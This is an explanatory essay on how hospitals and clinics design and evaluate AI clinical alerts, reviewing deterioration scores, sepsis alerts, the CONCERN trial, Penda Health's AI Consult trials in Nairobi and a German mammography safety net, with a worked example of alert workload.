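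The main result is an 18% reduction in the odds of death, after adjusting for differences in risk between the two groups. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so part of the apparent improvement came from the later patients already being at lower risk. When deaths are this common, the odds also fall by a larger percentage than the number of deaths. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower the original death rate from 23.1% to 19.8%. That is about 14% fewer deaths, or one fewer for every 30 high-risk patients, which would still be a large benefit.

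### How much of the benefit came from the alert

The study's before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts drove the fall in mortality, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Pennic writes that the study did prove this. Xi (2026) more accurately calls the result an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, a physician's digest of the study.

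Several other things did change. Andy Anderson, a co-author of the study, said in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026) that the project had shown the need to standardise the response teams and have a full team available around the clock. The hospitals also trained their staff, and the health system was finishing its move to Epic's record software during the rollout. Better-staffed teams could save lives without a new alert, and RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to the programme as a whole.

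The extra team visits seem too few to explain the whole fall in deaths. Activations rose by about 12 per 100 high-risk stays, and adjusted deaths fell by about 3 per 100. If the extra activations had produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life, which is hard to believe, especially since transfers to intensive care barely changed. Some of the benefit may have come from teams reaching patients earlier whom they would have visited anyway, and some from the training and staffing.

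The score also decided who counted as high-risk. If the project led nurses to check patients more often, the software had more chances to catch a brief spike in the score of someone only mildly ill. Adding such patients to the high-risk group would lower its death rate even if no more patients survived. Risk adjustment should correct for some of this, but only as far as the records show how ill each patient was.

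The Epic index isn't an especially good predictor either. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores across nearly 363,000 patient stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. Only eCART predicted deterioration better than the first version of NEWS, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The Epic index did not, even though NEWS is simple enough for a nurse to calculate by hand. If the RWJBarnabas programme saved lives, it probably did so mostly because the right people reliably came to the bedside. A hospital that installs the same score without organising a response should not expect the same result.

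### What earlier sepsis alerts showed

Before this, the most prominent results came from TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert that researchers at Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals. The alert went to the clinicians already treating the patient, who had to evaluate it and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 septic patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

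Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it contrasts fast responses with slow or absent ones and doesn't show what would have happened without the software. Clinicians may also respond fastest to patients with textbook symptoms, or to patients on well-staffed shifts, and those patients might do better anyway.

Henry and colleagues (2022) interviewed clinicians who used TREWS and saw themselves as working with the system rather than replacing their own judgement with it. The clinicians came to trust it by using it and because colleagues endorsed it, without needing to understand the model. It also helped that the design left the decision to them.

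An older study found less favourable results for alerts to the treating team. Ginestra and colleagues (2019) surveyed nurses and prescribers (mostly doctors) at a Philadelphia teaching hospital within six hours of a machine-learning sepsis alert. Only 24% of the nurses and 13% of the prescribers said they had found anything new about the patient after responding. The alert changed the treatment, according to 30% of the nurses and 9% of the prescribers. Half of the nurses and fewer than a third of the prescribers replied to the survey, so the true figures could be quite different.

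Models have improved greatly since then, but a better model doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because whether an alert adds information depends partly on who receives it. The prescribers in Philadelphia often already knew that the patient was ill, and in those cases a more accurate alert would still have been redundant.

### A randomized trial based on nurses' charting

The strongest evidence comes from *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), which tested software that infers from nurses' charting how worried they are about a patient. Its alert did not interrupt anyone or summon a team. A worried nurse takes readings more often than the rules require and writes extra notes, patterns that doctors rarely notice. The nurse may have seen that the patient looks pale or is slightly confused, two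 early signs mentioned in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

CONCERN turns them into a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. It updates the icon every hour, starting after the patient's first day in hospital. Anyone on the team can open it to see what the colour is based on.

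The researchers randomly chose 37 of 74 units in four hospitals to show the icon, and ran the trial for a year in each of two health systems. The rules for calling for help stayed the same in all units. Among 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in units with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). The average stay was about 15 hours shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely.

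In units with the icon, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in units without it. NEJM Journal Watch converts this difference to one death prevented for every 250 patients. That probably overstates the benefit a little, because the units without the icon included 12 intensive-care units and those with it included nine. Applying the adjusted hazard ratio to the 0.95% rate gives roughly one death prevented for every 300 patients.

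The trial may have overstated the icon's effect on deaths because it counted only each patient's first serious event. A patient who was moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death, and the icon led to more transfers. But units with the icon had about 130 fewer deaths than the other units' rate would predict, and only about 60 extra transfers. Even if all of those extra patients had died, their deaths would explain less than half of the difference. A comparison of all hospital deaths, whatever happened first, would be more convincing.

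The extra transfers may be part of how the icon helped. Intensive care may be the right treatment for a patient whose organs are starting to fail, even though hospitals often count a transfer there as a bad outcome. The trial can't show whether the transfers prevented deaths, because the researchers randomly assigned only the icon, not the treatment that followed.

The nurse who did the extra charting learned little from a red icon, since her own concern had helped to produce it, but the doctor learned something new. That may be why CONCERN seems to have avoided the problem seen in Philadelphia, where nurses and doctors both received a warning based on data they had often already interpreted.

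### Which patients a better score can help

A Danish study suggests that more sophisticated software adds little for most patients. *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared NEWS with a machine-learning model in over two million admissions to 15 hospitals. The model also used laboratory results and medical history. Its AUC for predicting death within 24 hours was 0.93, compared with 0.90 for NEWS. The researchers then asked how much this difference would matter in practice, using a measure called net benefit:

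net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × p / (1 − p)) / number of patients

Here p is the risk of death at which a clinician would want to act. If p is 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one true alarm.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, breaks down the results by risk.

| Patients | Extra deaths correctly predicted by machine learning, per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
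| All | 1.9 at most |
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 |

The title of Yesil's article overstates the finding. The study measured how well the model predicted deaths in old records, so it doesn't show that the predictions would have saved anyone. The gain among low-risk patients also had to be small, because very few of them die within a day.

Patients with a NEWS of 7 or more already qualify for an emergency response, so a model that flags them isn't finding new cases. It could still help a stretched response team decide whom to visit first when several patients qualify at once. An alert that predicts death within a day will rarely help patients like Mrs Hall, who had a score of 1 on her first morning. Her problem could take days to kill her, and a trend in her pulse or a nurse's concern is more likely to reveal it.

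### Who should receive the alert

None of these studies randomly assigned the same alert to different recipients, so the choice of recipient depends on indirect evidence and on what each person can do. Some studies also mixed recipients. For example, Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomized study of 2,740 patients in which alerts went to nurses and physicians or to a rapid response team.

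| Recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Already there; can repeat a reading in a minute | Often worried already; cannot order most treatments |
| Treating doctor | Knows the patient and can change the plan | May be busy or off duty; may defend an earlier diagnosis |
| Remote screening nurse | Can reject false alarms before they reach the ward | Sees the chart and not the patient; adds a step |
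| Rapid response team | Can examine and treat at once | Doesn't know the patient; each visit takes the team from others |

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested the Epic index on four general medicine units of one hospital, with alerts sent to the patient's own nurse and physician. According to The Hospitalist, a score of 65 prompted the two to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers compared patients scoring just below 65 with those just above it. These patients should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the alert. This design isolates the alert's effect better than a before-and-after comparison, but only for patients near the threshold.

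The share of patients who had an escalation (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold. Deaths did not fall, but a study of four units could easily miss a modest effect.

This study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the RWJBarnabas programme aimed to increase calls. Both views can be right. If the nurse and doctor treat the patient early, she may not need the team. But they may also fail to call the team because they have just discussed her and feel that they are managing her care adequately. Fewer calls are an improvement only if patients do at least as well, so a designer should not judge an alert by the number of calls alone.

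Nurses can screen alerts before they reach the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and contacted the hospital's rapid response team. Patients were less likely to die within 30 days where the system was in use, though this study was not randomized either.

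*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar arrangements. In Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output and decides whether to escalate. Patients received antibiotics sooner with this system. A telemedicine service for five emergency departments combined automated monitoring with nurses who guided the staff through sepsis care. The share of patients who received every step of a standard treatment bundle rose from 68% to 78%. Neither result shows that more patients survived.

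Who should get the alert first depends on how urgent it is and what share of alerts are false. If patients who trigger it often need treatment within the hour, it should go straight to people who can examine and treat them. If most alerts are false, having a nurse screen them first saves the response team time but adds a short delay. In either case, the bedside nurse should also be told, because she often knows something that isn't in the record.

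Alerting only the treating doctor at night is a poor choice, but she still needs to know about the alert because she may have to change the plan in the morning. An alert sent to several people also needs one named person who must respond, or each may assume that another has gone to the patient.

### Alerting a team that has never met the patient

Suppose Dr Reyes kept to her plan, and at 2 a.m. the next day Mrs Hall's pulse is 124, she is breathing 24 times a minute, her temperature is 38.4°C and her systolic blood pressure has dropped to 98. Her NEWS2 total is 7. The response team has never seen her, so nobody on it has already decided that she is just sore.

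However, the team can anchor on the alert. The treatment in "Sepsis alert: start antibiotics and fluids" may well be what she needs, because a bowel leak can cause sepsis. But antibiotics won't close the leak, and a team that thinks it already has the diagnosis may not call a surgeon. A blood clot in the lungs, another danger after surgery, can also cause a fast pulse, rapid breathing, a mild fever and low blood pressure. A team that has already read "sepsis" in the alert may take each of these signs as confirmation.

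A bare score avoids naming the wrong disease but gives the team nowhere to start. A better message would report what changed and ask for an examination:

"Since noon, her pulse has risen from 104 to 124 and her breathing rate from 16 to 24 a minute, while her systolic pressure has fallen from 122 to 98. She needs a bedside examination now, before you decide on a cause."

Examining the patient first need not delay urgent treatment, because staff can give oxygen or support a falling blood pressure before they know the cause. If the examination suggests infection, staff can start the sepsis protocol at once.

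Dr Reyes's note could also anchor the team's judgement. The team needs some facts from it straight away, such as the operation, current drugs and allergies, and the bedside nurse can supply these. The diagnosis of pain can wait until the team has examined the patient, when a tender abdomen would be hard to dismiss. They can then ask whether pain explains what they found.

No study has compared this wording with an alert that names sepsis. Including a correct diagnosis would sometimes help. The case for leaving it out is strongest when several illnesses could produce the same readings, as they could here. In an emergency department where most patients who trigger the alert have sepsis, naming it may save more time than it wastes.

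DIHI, the health innovation institute at Duke University, built a deterioration alert that pages staff and then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. This spares staff repeated pages and gives new data time to arrive. RWJBarnabas also paused alerts for six hours after a rapid response. But if the team at Mrs Hall's bedside settles on the wrong cause, no alert will prompt them to reconsider during those six hours. The software should alert them sooner if her pulse keeps rising or her blood pressure keeps falling after treatment, and the new alert should show how her readings have changed since the team left.

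## Flags raised once the clinician has recorded a decision

Seventeen hours before Mrs Hall's readings set off the deterioration alert, Dr Reyes saved a note planning more pain relief and discharge the next day. Ward software could have compared the note with the six pulse readings, found that they didn't fit together well, and shown Dr Reyes a flag while she was still near the bed.

In this design, the software checks each decision as the clinician records it and interrupts her only if it finds a possible problem. It therefore doesn't influence her first assessment or flag things she has already dealt with. But every flag contradicts something she has just written, and people are reluctant to revise a view they have stated.

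The most closely studied example is AI Consult, which the company Penda Health built into the electronic records at its clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a year of supervised work. AI Consult sends the record of each visit, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which looks for errors and gaps.

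### From a button to an automatic check

In the first version, which Penda introduced in 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that they pressed it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, though use rose from 4% to 47% during that time. Clinicians often skipped the button when a case looked familiar. The researchers warn that people won't use a tool they have to ask for when they are overconfident.

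Even when clinicians asked for advice, it led to no change in the notes in 62% of the 1,469 records that physicians reviewed from the button version (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 records, and in 67 of these the clinician's final notes reflected some or all of it. The advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 records, only about a fifth of those that contained such a risk. So clinicians took up harmful advice more readily than they corrected their own mistakes, perhaps because adding a suggested drug is easier than taking back a decision. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result.

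Some of the model's errors came from a lack of local context. It treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner. It also read "FGC", the clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

### Choosing the moment

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a check that runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how the company decided when to run it.

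Penda first tried checking the record when the patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had made a decision, but she had often explained it to the patient too, and clinicians found it uncomfortable to go back on what they had just said. Penda therefore moved the check earlier, to when the clinician finishes typing in the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests ordered, diagnosis or medications and clicks elsewhere.

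Software can detect when a clinician leaves a field, which is a reasonable sign that she has finished a thought. This method fails if she writes her notes late. Some of Penda's clinicians were used to completing their records after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, so the alert appeared when the patient was no longer there to re-examine. Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

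Testing also exposed a loop in which dismissing one red alert could trigger another. If an alert about the previous field appeared while a clinician was still writing her notes, she had to click on it to dismiss it, and the software counted that click as leaving the notes field. It then checked the unfinished notes and produced another red alert. The engineers fixed this by no longer counting the dismissal of an alert as leaving a field.

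Speed also mattered. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they saw that responses had become slow because so many clinics were sending requests at once. The engineers rewrote the code until the average response took less than three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o over models that reason for longer, because their advice might have been better but would have arrived after the clinician had moved on.

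Checking field by field only partly protects the clinician's first assessment. She records her history and examination independently, but the check on her notes runs before she enters a diagnosis, so its output may name one before she has decided what is wrong. In an example Penda wrote to instruct the model, the notes describe a four-year-old with a high fever and a severe headache, and the model's response mentions possible meningitis. A designer who wants the clinician to reach her own diagnosis first could limit the early checks to missing facts, such as "neck stiffness not recorded".

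### Three levels of severity

Each response has a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Only red interrupts.

| Colour | What the clinician sees | Example from Penda's instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | A throat swab test ordered for a patient with inflamed tonsils |
| Yellow | A bell, which she can open or ignore | Lower abdominal pain, with no mention of urinary symptoms or periods |
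| Red | A pop-up she must acknowledge before going on | A feverish child with a severe headache, and no neurological examination |

The first design had only the red pop-up. Testing showed that many worthwhile suggestions were not serious enough for a pop-up, so Penda added the bell. It added the tick because clinicians could not tell whether the software had found nothing or was still working, and they waited in case an alert was coming.

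The tick can give clinicians false reassurance. When independent physicians later reviewed a sample of Penda's visits, they found a treatment error in 34% of those where the last treatment check had come back green. By these reviewers' standards, a clinician who takes the tick to mean "treatment correct" will be wrong about a third of the time. A tick labelled "check complete" would still show that the wait is over, without implying that the treatment is correct.

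Penda set the thresholds mainly by rewriting the instructions and examples it gave the model. Missing vital signs count as red because a clinician can't choose tests or make a diagnosis safely without them. Early versions also raised red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so often that acting on every one would have drastically changed how Penda's clinicians took notes. The details were reasonable to ask about, but Penda relaxed the threshold. Under the revised instructions, the model should not raise a red alert just because, for example, a patient with a mild sore throat has no sexual history on record.

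Instructions written in ordinary language are easy to change but also easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. The published instructions also list a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate as yellow in one place and red further down. A hospital that sets thresholds in ordinary language should run each test case through the model repeatedly and check that the colour stays the same.

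### Why alerts alone changed little

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can then change her decision or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the software checks again, and the colour usually improves. Penda used this to define its main measure of whether clinicians were acting on alerts:

left-in-red rate = visits in which the final check of any category was red / all visits

Penda ran the software in shadow mode for the clinicians without access to it, to find out what the rate would have been without alerts. The software checked their records in the same way and stored the results, but did not show them to the clinicians.

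In the first weeks, clinicians who saw the alerts left problems in the record at about the same rate as clinicians who didn't, 35% to 40%. Penda's reviewers judged most of the red alerts to be good, so poor advice was not the main reason the alerts made little difference at first.

In March 2025 Penda began coaching clinicians. Managers and respected colleagues in each clinic explained what the tool was for and went through real cases in which a red alert had improved someone's care. Clinicians also learned their own left-in-red rates and which tenth of their peers this put them in, and many were surprised. By the end of the study the rate had dropped to 20% among clinicians with alerts and was still about 40% among those without.

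Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda was also repairing the software over the same period. Early on, red alerts did not appear reliably and responses were slow, so some of the improvement may have come from clinicians seeing the alerts in time. Coaching also did not reach everyone. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate got worse again towards the end.

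The rate does track quality to some extent. This is how often the independent physicians found an error, according to the colour of the last check:

| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For tests, the alert's colour did not help identify errors. For diagnosis, the physicians found no serious error in more than half of the visits that ended in red. Reducing the share of visits that end in red to zero is therefore a doubtful goal, although the best tenth of clinicians achieved it. A clinician who clears every red alert must sometimes be following a wrong one or adding a phrase to the notes just to clear it. The rate also doesn't show whether a clinician considered the alert and disagreed or never read it.

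The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% in shadow mode. This result is encouraging and harder to dismiss. Clinicians with alerts seem to have learned what the software would flag and dealt with it before the first check. Red results fell for treatment decisions too, so clinicians were learning more than how to fill in the history.

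### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues used this rollout to measure the tool's effect. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study reports on 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

After coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. History-taking errors fell by 32% and errors in ordering tests by 10%. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. In the month before coaching, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors,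 but both differences could be due to chance.

The physicians on the panel judged care from written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, particularly when a reviewer is looking for gaps in the history. Note length matters less for judging unnecessary antibiotics, which appear in the record however long the notes are, and the panel did find fewer inappropriate drugs in the AI Consult group. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

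When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, helped with the analysis and writing, and chose the physicians on the panel. Random assignment and blind rating protect against some of the bias this could cause, but people with less at stake still needed to test the result.

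Penda reviewed 12 safety reports from staff, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The clinician was in the shadow-mode group, and nobody saw the several red alerts that AI Consult produced. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level, seen in the first weeks of the rollout. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but Penda could not tell whether the clinician saw the alert. In three of the other reports, a check of the record could not have helped, because the clinician had never recorded the crucial detail or the patient had left early.

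### The randomized trial

The stronger test is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged which cases counted as treatment failure.

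Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

It looks odd that the tool's group had more failures while the adjusted result leans in the tool's favour. Without adjustment the odds ratio is 1.08. The two figures can disagree if the groups saw patients in different places. Take two invented clinics, one of which has sicker patients:

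| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 failures in 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 failures in 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 failures in 500 (0.8%) | 15 failures in 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 49 failures in 2,000 (2.5%) | 35 failures in 2,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining the results.

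The real groups were uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The 2025 rollout had split the clinicians within each clinic, which prevents most of this imbalance, whereas the trial assigned them in blocks of four, six or eight. Clinicians also differ in skill and in how many patients they see, so a few clinicians with unusual results can shift a raw total based on fewer than 200 failures. The adjusted figure, which the researchers preferred, is the better estimate here, but it depends on a statistical model and is still compatible with no effect.

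NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% refers to the adjusted odds, and the number of failures was actually slightly higher with the tool.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a pop-up. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician decides, and those with serious illnesses are too few to change the average much.

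Clinicians' recorded decisions did improve again. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. This time, consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The trial supports the earlier finding about recorded decisions but does not establish whether such improvements make patients healthier.

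Two features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. The researchers added no incentives for using the tool, and in the earlier rollout the alerts had little effect before coaching. The trial also began four days after that rollout ended. If the new random assignment moved clinicians between groups, some in the comparison group had just spent eleven weeks learning from AI Consult's alerts.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

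The trial's expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them, mostly so in 42.4%, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel thought that the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. It found 716 responses unjustified, but only 232 responses were outright refusals. Even if the panel had objected to every refusal and every case of full compliance, at least 289 of the unjustified responses would have been partial compliance. The most common failure was probably fixing one thing and leaving the rest.

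That may be due as much to the alerts as to the clinicians. Advice with four parts makes it easy to do only the quickest one. Clinicians may also have had reasons that the panel could not see in the record. One of Penda's clinicians complained in Korom and colleagues' survey that the software marked injections red even after clinicians had written in the notes that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

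The panel's ratings also don't measure how often alerts gave clinicians new information, because an alert can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician already knew the information in it.

### A safety net for breast screening

Radiologists in Germany use a much narrower check of the same kind. Two of them read each screening mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of software from the company Vara at 12 screening sites.

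The AI's "safety net" stays hidden while the radiologist reads the mammogram. If she records it as normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious area. She must then either change her assessment or reject the alert.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Read with AI support | 260,739 |
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist had recorded the scan as normal | 2,233 |
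| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Waiting for radiologists to record a decision removed 44% of the possible alerts, because they had already seen a problem in those scans. The remaining alerts appeared about once in 117 examinations. Radiologists accepted 48% of these alerts, and one in 11 of all the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group.

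Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim is probably too strong, because a second radiologist read every scan and might have caught some of them. The outcomes of the 1,156 rejected alerts are also unknown. Some may have been false alarms, and others may have been cancers that will be found within two or three years.

The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, after adjustment, and no increase in recalls. The difference can't be attributed to the safety net alone, because the same software also labelled 59% of the AI group's scans "normal" in the work list before anyone read them. Those labels may have let radiologists give more attention to the other scans, and they also mean that radiologists weren't working entirely without the AI's opinion. Radiologists also chose scan by scan whether to use the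 software, and some used it for the scans labelled normal and then switched to another program for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a randomized trial would have avoided the problem. More than half of the estimated increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they did not need.

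The researchers say that showing the alert after radiologists record their decision limits automation bias. The radiologists rejected half of the alerts, which fits that view, but the study did not test showing the alert first.

A radiologist is unusually well placed to reconsider because she has not told anyone that the scan is normal, the image is still in front of her, and the mark shows her where to look. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI had left unlabelled. Reconsidering is harder for a clinical officer who has just promised a mother antibiotics, because changing the decision would mean taking back that promise.

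### Wording the flag

Vyonne Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was raised. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect. Njeri says that on any other day she would have missed it. One case can't show how often this happens, and she finds the advice helpful only about half the time. But the alert is a good model because it gave her a fact that a cold did not fully explain, suggested a check that took a minute, and left the diagnosis to her.

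Neither Penda nor the German sites compared different wordings, so the advice below is based on individual cases and on experiments with other kinds of output.

The flag should show the fact that conflicts with the recorded decision, because a general warning such as "Diagnosis may be incomplete" signals an error without giving the reason. In one of Korom and colleagues' examples, a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old. The red alert showed that the child's haemoglobin was 9.9 g/dL, her red cells were small, and the diagnosis did not mention anaemia. The clinician could confirm this in seconds and added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

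The flag should also show where the fact came from and when it was recorded. A clinician will treat this morning's haemoglobin differently from last year's, and a pulse counted by a nurse differently from one reported by a loose sensor. The time also lets the clinician notice if the software has not yet received her latest reading.

Finally, the flag should name one specific check. The anaemia alert also recommended re-evaluating the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering iron tests, asking about diet and updating the treatment plan, but a clinician could clear it by adding a single diagnosis and do none of the rest. The check should be something she can do now, with a result that could change her plan. The drawback is that any specific check hints at an explanation. If the flag prompts Dr Reyes to examine the abdomen, she may not think about a clot in the lungs.

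When Dr Reyes saves her note about Mrs Hall, the flag might read:

"Her pulse rose from 66 at 8 am yesterday to 98 at 6 am today (nurses' readings). Today's note records no abdominal examination. Please examine her abdomen before confirming tomorrow's discharge."

Whether this flag should interrupt the clinician depends as much on her decision as on Mrs Hall's pulse. A yellow bell would be enough if she plans to keep Mrs Hall in hospital and repeat the readings in an hour. A pop-up is easier to justify if she has ordered Mrs Hall to be sent home, because nobody will be taking her pulse there.

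Dr Reyes should also be able to answer the flag in a few words, such as "Examined, soft, not tender". The software could then stop repeating the flag unless the patient's pulse rises further. The hospital would also know that Dr Reyes had considered the flag, which it can't learn from a left-in-red rate.

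## Alert numbers, workload and trust

Dr Reyes can answer one flag in a few words. But if the software raises twenty a day across the hospital, each should send someone back to a patient, and most of those visits may find nothing new. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides how staff spend several hours a day.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital, 12 of the 300 ward patients are deteriorating today, and staff have already recognised six of them. Software with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% would flag, on average, 8.4 of the 12 deteriorating patients and 5% of the other 288, which is 14.4, for a total of about 23 flags. If the software detects recognised and unrecognised patients equally well, an average of 4.2 flags would identify deteriorating patients whom staff had not already recognised.

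re-assessments per newly found patient = all flags / correct flags that are news = 22.8 / 4.2 = 5.4

At ten minutes each, the re-assessments take 3.8 hours a day, or 54 minutes for each newly found patient.

The hospital could suppress flags for patients whom staff have already recognised. It could also set a stricter threshold, which in this example raises specificity to 98% but lowers sensitivity to 50%.

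| Design | Flags a day | Positive predictive value | New-information yield | New patients found | Re-assessments per new patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 22.8 | 37% | 18% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Suppress flags about recognised patients | 18.6 | 23% | 23% | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Stricter threshold | 11.8 | 51% | 26% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Both | 8.8 | 34% | 34% | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Suppression saves 42 minutes a day and loses no new patients, but it lowers the positive predictive value from 37% to 23% because every flag it removes was correct. A hospital that judged the software by positive predictive value alone would think suppression had made it worse and would prefer the stricter threshold without suppression, even though half of the correct flags at that threshold repeat what staff already know.

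The last column can also mislead because it is an average. With suppression in place, moving from the strict threshold back to the looser one adds 9.8 flags and finds 1.2 more patients. Finding each extra patient therefore takes about eight re-assessments, or 82 minutes. Noticing a dangerous decline may well justify that time, if staff have it.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports a similar trade-off on a real ward with 24 beds. Adding a rule that any single very abnormal vital sign raises an alarm would catch one more event every ten days, but would also produce about 14 more alarms in that time, 13 of them false.

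The example overstates the software's benefit, because patients whom staff have already recognised probably have more obvious abnormalities and should be easier for the software to find. If it found 90% of the recognised patients and 50% of the others, its overall sensitivity would still be 70%, but it would find only three new patients, and clinicians would do 7.6 re-assessments for every new patient found.

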